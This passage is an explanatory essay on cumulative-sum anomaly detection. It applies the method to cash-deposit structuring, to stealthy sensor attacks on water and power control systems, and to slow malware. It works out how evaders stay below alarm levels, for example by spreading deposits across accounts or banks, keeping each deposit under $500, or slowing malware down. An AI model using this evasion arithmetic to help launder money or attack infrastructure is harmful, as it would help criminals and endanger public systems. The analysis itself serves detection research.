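A bank could add up a whole calendar month instead and raise an alarm above $40,000. That would catch her on the fifth day. But any total that restarts on a fixed date has a weak point. She could bring $40,000 on January 31 and another $40,000 on February 1 without raising an alarm.

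### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no such date. Each day the bank adds the day's deposits to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and sets the total to zero if it has become negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the amount deposited on day t and S₀ is zero. The bank raises an alarm when Sₜ is above the alarm level h. With k = $1,000 and h = $10,000, the rule treats steady depositors as follows.

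| Deposited each day | Daily change in the total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| $9,900 | +$8,900 | Day 2 |
| $3,000 | +$2,000 | Day 6 |
| $2,000 | +$1,000 | Day 11 |
| $1,500 | +$500 | Day 21 |
| $1,000 | 0 | Never |

The most that anyone can bank unnoticed is easy to work out. The rule never subtracts more than k a day, so after n days the running total is at least the sum of all deposits minus nk. If there has been no alarm, the deposits can't exceed

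h + nk.

Over 30 days, the limit is $10,000 + $30,000 = $40,000, less than a seventh of what she could deposit under the daily cutoff. The limit holds however she times the deposits. Splitting a day's cash into smaller deposits doesn't help her, because the bank adds them together.

If negative totals were not set to zero, an account that sat idle for a year would build up a credit of $365,000, which its owner could use in one day.

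The main burden of evasion is now the time it takes. The person with $45,000 could bank it in five days under the daily cutoff, but needs 35 days under the cumulative rule. The $260,000 that was barely worth splitting in the earlier example would take 250 days.

Over longer periods, the allowance (k) matters far more than the alarm level (h). An evader can deposit $375,000 in a year without triggering an alarm, and only $10,000 of that comes from h. Halving h would reduce the total by $5,000, while halving k would reduce it by $182,500. A low alarm level mainly limits how much she can deposit quickly.

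### False alarms at a shop

A low allowance causes frequent alarms for businesses that take cash. Suppose a shop banks $3,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the bank resets the total after each alarm. With an allowance of k = $1,000, the shop sets off an alarm about every six days. The bank can give the shop a larger allowance, but the owner could then add some drug money to the takings without setting off an alarm.

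| Allowance | Average time between false alarms | Extra cash the owner could add in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | About 6 days | None |
| $3,000 | About 4 months | $10,000 |
| $3,200 | Almost 3 years | $16,000 |
| $3,500 | Centuries | $25,000 |

The times come from a standard approximation that treats each day's takings as independent and normally distributed, and the last column ignores chance variation. But a real shop's takings vary by season. If this shop took $4,500 a day in December, the rule would raise an alarm on the eleventh day, even with the $3,500 allowance.

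The bank also has to learn how much the shop normally takes in. An owner who mixes in drug money from the day he opens the account will seem to run a busier shop, so the bank will allow him higher deposits.

### More names, more banks, more time

The limit of h + nk applies to each running total separately. Eight people with one account each can together deposit $320,000 in 30 days, which is more than one person could deposit under the daily cutoff. One person with accounts at eight banks can deposit the same amount alone, unless the banks combine their totals. A patient person can also deposit $1,000 a day indefinitely without triggering the rule.

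A cumulative rule works best against people who need to move a lot of money quickly and have few names to use. It limits how much a patient evader can move in a given period, but it doesn't identify her.

### Sensor readings just inside the alarm limit

Water works and power grids face a similar problem, with sensor readings instead of deposits. A controller reads the sensors and operates pumps and valves, while a detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs by more than a set limit. An attacker who has taken over a sensor can send false readings that each stay just within the limit and gradually move the plant into a dangerous state.

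Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared rules that judge each prediction error separately with rules that use a cumulative sum of the errors. Their attacker knows the model, the rule and the alarm level. If the rule judges each error separately, she can falsify every reading by the full alarm level. With a cumulative sum, she can use up the alarm level once, and after that she can falsify each reading only by the allowance, like the depositor who can then deposit only $1,000 a day.

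This attacker never sets off an alarm, so every detector would have a detection rate of zero. The researchers instead measured how far she could push the plant in a given time and compared detectors that raised false alarms equally often. Most of the earlier work they reviewed used rules without memory.

One test used a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker made a sensor report that a tank was filling more slowly than it was. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to make the reported level 0.3 metres too low to cause a spill. The test used 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. A detector that judged each reading alone let the attacker spill a large amount of water unless its alarm threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. A detector that used a cumulative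 sum prevented a spill at a setting that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues consider this false-alarm rate tolerable, though it comes to more than eight a day. The rate is also uncertain, because they estimated it from eight hours of normal operation, enough time for only about three false alarms.

The second test used network traffic recorded at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. The researchers couldn't attack a working utility, so they calculated what an attacker could have done to the recorded signals in ten minutes. The cumulative sum again left her less room to alter the signals. She had even less when the model predicted a signal from both its own past and a closely related signal, provided she controlled only one of the two.

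The third system was a simulated power grid, in which the attacker altered control commands to move the frequency away from 60 hertz. The cumulative sum did better here too, except at alarm levels so low that a false alarm came about every two and a half seconds.

Three quite different systems thus gave similar results, but memory only slowed some of the attacks. In another part of the treatment plant, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, where it is acidic enough to damage the equipment. She succeeded against all three models, taking more than five minutes with the best and less than three with the other two. An attacker who controls every sensor and every pump can do even better by reporting exactly what the model predicts, which leaves the detector no errors to add up except noise.

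### Cutoffs that change with the time of day

An operator can also vary the alarm level over time. A lower level detects attacks sooner but raises more false alarms, so it makes sense to use one when an attack would do the most harm. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) worked out the best 24-hour schedule of alarm levels for a simulated water network. They assumed that the damage in each hour is proportional to water demand, and that the attacker knows the schedule, starts at the most damaging time, and continues until detected.

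The table compares the best fixed cutoff with the best schedule when investigating a false alarm costs 8 units and changing the cutoff costs 10.

| | Fixed cutoff | Changing cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time the detector needs | 6 hours | 23 hours until hour 11, 1 hour around midday, 3 hours later on |
| Worst attack starts | Hour 9 | Hour 13 |
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 |
| Cost of false alarms and changes | 83 | 100 |
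| Total loss | 182 | 139 |

The schedule reduces the total loss by almost a quarter, entirely because the attacker does less damage; the operator loses somewhat more to false alarms and changes. In the model, an attacker who starts in the morning, when the cutoff is high, isn't safe, because the evidence against her keeps growing and the detector can act on it once the cutoff drops.

The advantage shrinks as changes become more expensive, and from a cost of 45 units per change the best schedule is a fixed cutoff. The example also uses a poor detector, since the costs imply that the best fixed cutoff produces about ten false alarms a day. The model assumes that the detector eventually catches every attack, which isn't true of the treatment plant attackers who stayed within the allowance.

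### Drawing the alarm level at random

To stay just below the alarm level, an attacker has to know what it is. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the operator draw the level at random at the start of each period. The attacker knows the possible levels and their odds but not which one was drawn. The operator makes one draw for a whole series of readings, unlike the tax office in its audit lottery.

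A small invented example shows what the operator gains.

| Alarm level | Cost of false alarms per period | Most damage an undetected attack can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Lax | $4,000 | $12,000 |

The operator loses $12,000 per period if he always uses the strict level and $16,000 if he always uses the lax one. If he instead picks the level at random, choosing the lax one time in six, his average loss falls to $11,000. False alarms cost him $9,000 of that, and attacks cost him the other $2,000. A small attack always succeeds and does $2,000 of damage, while a large attack succeeds only one time in six, so it also does $2,000 on average.

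Umsonst and colleagues prove when such a lottery can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own plan. The operator's loss from the extra false alarms at the second-laxest level, compared with the laxest, must be no greater than the damage he expects at the laxest. Otherwise he should use the laxest level all the time. The expected damage is an average over the attacker's possible aims, since the operator may not know whether she wants to overflow a tank or empty it.

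The proof assumes that the attack fits within a single period and that an attacker who sets off an alarm gets nothing. Both assumptions help the operator. The researchers call the second one strong and mostly beneficial to the defender, but argue that operators of critical systems have to react quickly and that attackers don't want to lose a hard-won foothold. That assumption would be a poor fit for a launderer who can open another account. The researchers also evaluated the method numerically on a process with four water tanks, but they used a detector without memory, so the example doesn't show how well random levels combine with a cumulative sum.

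### Can an evader escape by slowing down?

The depositor who banks $1,000 a day escapes the cumulative sum because the rule subtracts an allowance for each day that passes. A rule that subtracts an allowance for each event instead might not have this gap. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) makes this argument about malware that adapts its behaviour to avoid detection.

The detector marks some of a computer's events as unusual, such as a rare combination of program and command. In the setting that Luo studied, it marked about 2.7% of ordinary events and about 9% of those in the attack. One unusual event proves little, but a long run with too many of them is hard to explain by chance. The number of events needed is

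N = (z₁ + z₂)² × q(1 − q)/d²,

where q is the ordinary rate of 2.7% and d is the difference between the two rates, 6.3 percentage points. The values z₁ = 4.75 and z₂ = 1.28 stand for a false alarm risk of one in a million and a 90% chance of catching the malware. This gives about 240 events.

The formula doesn't include time. Malware that acts every 7.5 seconds reaches 240 events in half an hour, and malware that acts once an hour takes ten days. The detector would catch both about a quarter of the way through a job of 1,000 actions, which would take the first about two hours and the second about six weeks.

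Luo allows for exceptions. Malware that needs fewer than about 240 actions can finish before the detector has enough evidence, and a short task such as copying a password file might need only a few. Malware whose actions look like ordinary ones adds nothing unusual to the count. If the detector starts a new count every hour, malware that acts once a minute never adds more than 60 events to a count. The detector can avoid this by keeping one continuous count and using a test that limits the risk of false alarms however long it runs.

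A less obvious assumption is that the detector counts only the malware's events. On a real computer, other programs keep running while the malware waits. In Luo's formula for diluted activity, the number of malware events needed for detection grows in proportion to c, the number of all events divided by the number of malware events. If malware produces half of all events, c is 2 and detection takes about 480 malware events. If the malware then slows down tenfold while the other programs continue as before, c rises to 11 and detection takes about 2,640. The job of 1,000 actions would be discovered about halfway through at full speed, but would probably finish unnoticed at the slower speed.

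Luo expects dilution to expose malware because harmless filler actions raise its total activity. But malware doesn't need filler if it waits between actions while other programs generate events. Adding up activity over time therefore catches slow malware only if the defender can tell which events belong together.

In the live test, the malware ran 150 reconnaissance commands in each phase, at regular or irregular intervals. Irregular timing defeated a separate check for machine-like rhythm but not the count, which found about 32 unusual events where about 9.5 would be normal. The odds of that happening by chance are roughly one in a hundred million or less. The count ran only after the test, on recorded data, not in the working detector. The test doesn't show whether slowing down would defeat the count, because the average interval was 7.5 seconds in every phase. Luo has registered an experiment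 on slower malware but reports no results from it.

Luo's work is a preprint with a single author, who built both the malware and the detector. The arithmetic is easy to check, but 240 is an estimate for one kind of attack on one machine. Luo acknowledges that very slow attacks, at one action an hour, may escape the system. On a public set of recorded attacks, a related detector that judged events one by one flagged about 82% of the events in an openly aggressive attack, but only 23% to 42% in a slow one that resembled normal use.

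### Linking events to one person

Banks and malware detectors can add up activity only after identifying which deposits or programs belong together. Banks can use names, addresses and shared accounts. For malware, Luo proposes grouping programs that share a parent program or send data to the same destination, and treats wrong groupings as a drawback of the method.

If a bank fails to connect two accounts that belong to one evader, she gets two allowances. If it wrongly connects the accounts of three market traders who each bank $700 a day, their joint total grows by $1,100 a day and sets off an alarm on the tenth day, although none of them would ever set one off alone. The bank's standard for matching accounts is a second cutoff, and evaders can try to stay below it, for instance by using a different address.

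The rule also has to cover small amounts. Some American banks start recording who makes a deposit at $500. If the rule left out deposits below that amount, an evader could deposit any sum in lots of $499 or less, including $40,000 in 81 deposits. To prevent this, the bank has to identify people even when they deposit as little as $50.

To maintain a cumulative sum, the bank needs to store only one number per customer, which it can update each day without the earlier deposits. But an officer judging whether an alarm is justified will want to see those deposits, as will a customer who disputes the alarm, so the bank would probably keep the full history.

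Adding up deposits across banks would require the banks to share each customer's total with one another, or a central office to keep it. An evader could then no longer deposit up to the threshold at each bank, but the system would also create a record of ordinary people's cash deposits that officials could use for other purposes and thieves could steal. Unlike the cash report, a shared total would cover every customer who deposits cash, including the great majority whose deposits never come near the threshold.
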